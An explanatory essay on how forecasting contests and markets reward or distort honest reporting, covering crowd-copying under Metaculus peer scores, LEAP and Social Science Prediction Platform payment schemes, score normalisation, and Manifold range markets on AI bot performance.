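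Adding up scores across questions has a large effect on rankings. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd out of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that group. The bot answered more questions than most of the field, but it ranked below the middle of the entrants who answered about as many.

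### Copying the crowd

Members who know little or nothing about a question can score better by copying the average of the other forecasts than by leaving the question blank. Suppose two other members give an event 20 and 60 per cent, and a third copies their average of 40. The copier's peer score is +14 if the event happens and +6 if it doesn't. The copier gains either way because the log score and the Brier score both penalise two differing forecasts more, on average, than their midpoint. Sempere and Lawsen prove the equivalent result for the Brier score. Copying gains the most on questions where the others disagree most.

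Copying the crowd's forecast does not move it, but it makes the crowd slower to react, because many stale copies dilute the effect of a forecast with new information. Copying also makes forecasters appear to agree more than they do. If ten forecasters have looked into a question and ninety have copied the average of those ten, the standard deviation of all hundred forecasts is about a third of that of the ten.

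The copying incentive was part of a 2021 dispute about Metaculus's points system at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that on many questions a member gained points even by being as wrong as possible. Somebody who spent a second on each of a thousand questions would beat somebody who spent an hour on one. Everybody agreed that the score was proper, but the critics complained that it gave people the wrong reasons to take part and too little reason to work hard.

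Metaculus' founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site should slightly reward participation because more forecasts make it more useful, and that accurate forecasts still earned many more points. The best strategy for easy points was to repeat the existing forecast, which did not make it less accurate. Astral Codex Ten called this partly reassuring, but noted that a thousand people all saying 35.8 per cent make a forecast look far more certain than it is.

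Metaculus replaced those points in late 2023. In tournaments it now often hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period, so that members have to think for themselves. Under the older tournament rules, an organiser could make forecasts during this hidden period count for half or even all of a member's coverage, the share of a question's life for which they had a forecast in place. Metaculus can also use a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast that stands at a chosen moment, normally when the crowd's forecast appears, so a member who waits to copy the crowd scores nothing. The spot score doesn't reward later updates, which is a drawback for AI questions that stay open while several new models come out.

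Peer scores add up to zero, so a forecaster who shares useful evidence raises other people's scores and lowers their own. Sempere and Lawsen think this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come without explanation. They also describe how anonymous pollsters published doubtful election polls that moved prices on PredictIt, a betting site. They worry that forecasting contests could attract similar tricks as they grow. RAND's contest paid separate prizes for comments that identified the factors behind a forecast, which gave people some reason to explain their forecasts.

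### Flat fees and accuracy prizes

The organisers of LEAP, the expert panel on AI, mostly pay people for answering. According to Murphy and colleagues, experts receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys (about $167 a survey), superforecasters receive $1,000, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. Members can also win accuracy prizes, and answering a question never lowers their chance of winning one. An expert who gives very wide ranges therefore has no reason to leave, so the panel's combined forecast includes the views of people who are unsure.

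LEAP bases its prizes on proper scores, namely the Brier score for probabilities, the pinball loss for quantiles and the squared error for single estimates. Murphy and colleagues warn, citing Lichtendahl and Winkler, that forecasters may lose the incentive to be honest if payments are not proportional to accuracy, and that large prizes for the top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. How much this matters for LEAP depends on how steeply its prizes rise, which the paper does not specify.

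A less obvious risk comes from the institute's practice of adjusting scores for each question's difficulty before working out prizes. Murphy and colleagues mention subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but leave the full method for later. Subtracting the other members' mean score is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation can make a proper score improper, just as dividing by a benchmark's score does.

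Suppose half the panel gives an event a 10 per cent chance and the other half gives it 30 per cent. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If it doesn't, they are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation makes an error on a "no" count four times as much as the same error on a "yes", so a member who believes the chance is 20 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting about 6 per cent. The institute could avoid this by fixing the divisor before anybody knows the outcome.

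The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a similar scheme for forecasts of research results. Members must complete at least 80 per cent of the surveys in each half-year, which stops them from choosing only easy questions. They receive $200 for each half-year, and those in the top accuracy tier get another $300. A bonus with a cut-off tempts forecasters near it to exaggerate, as a prize for one winner does, but those who expect to finish well above or below it have little to gain by doing so.

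The simplest scheme that rewards honest reporting would pay everybody in proportion to their score, but strong incentives would be expensive. Metaculus' main contest for bots has a $50,000 pot, according to its *FutureEval* (2026), and Metaculus counted 111 bots from outside developers and 297 scored questions in spring 2026. An equal split would come to about $1.50 per forecast. If the organisers paid each bot $1.50 minus $1.50 times the Brier penalty, a report ten percentage points from the truth would cost its developer 1.5 cents on average. Concentrating the money on a few winners gives developers a much stronger reason to improve their bots, but also a stronger reason to misreport.

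### Markets on numeric ranges

A prediction market can also produce a range without any one person having to give one. The organiser divides the possible values of a quantity into bands, and traders buy shares that pay out if the outcome falls inside their band. In Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score*, traders use play money to bet on the best bot's score in a Metaculus tournament, as a percentage of the top five people's average. There are twelve bands, from under 20 per cent to over 120. In one snapshot, the band from 90 to 100 per cent had the highest price, at 29, and the band above 120 was priced at 3. If we treat the prices as probabilities and spread each one evenly over its band, the median is about 92 per cent and the central 60 per cent range runs from about 75 to 105.

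Traders earn money by correcting prices, including prices that are too concentrated. Suppose a trader divides 100 units of play money among the bands in proportion to their own probabilities, and the trades are too small to move the prices. If they gave the band above 120 an 8 per cent chance when its price was 3 per cent, and the outcome lands there, they end up with 100 × 8/3, or 267 units. If they gave the band from 90 to 100 a 20 per cent chance and the outcome lands there, they end up with 69. The logarithm of the factor by which the trader's money grows or shrinks equals the difference between their log score and the market's. A trader who wants the highest expected logarithm of wealth should therefore divide the money according to what they honestly believe.

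As with the peer score, someone who knows less than the market should expect to lose and is better off staying out. But copying the current price earns nothing, because traders are scored against that price rather than against individuals' scattered opinions. When an unsure person leaves, prices don't change until someone else trades.

Markets also distort forecasts. The top band pays the same for 121 per cent as for 500, so traders have no reason to forecast how far beyond the limit the outcome might go, which is a serious gap for a quantity like the time horizon. In a market that uses real money, a long wait for the payout can also keep prices from matching what traders believe. Suppose a share that pays out if the result is *not* in the top band costs 97 cents, and traders think it is worth 99, with a year to go. The expected return is about 2 per cent, so a trader who could earn 5 per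 cent elsewhere will not buy it. The top band then stays at 3 cents although traders think it is worth 1, and the market's range is wider than the one they believe. Astral Codex Ten discusses a proposed remedy, in which the organiser invests the stakes in an index fund until the question resolves.
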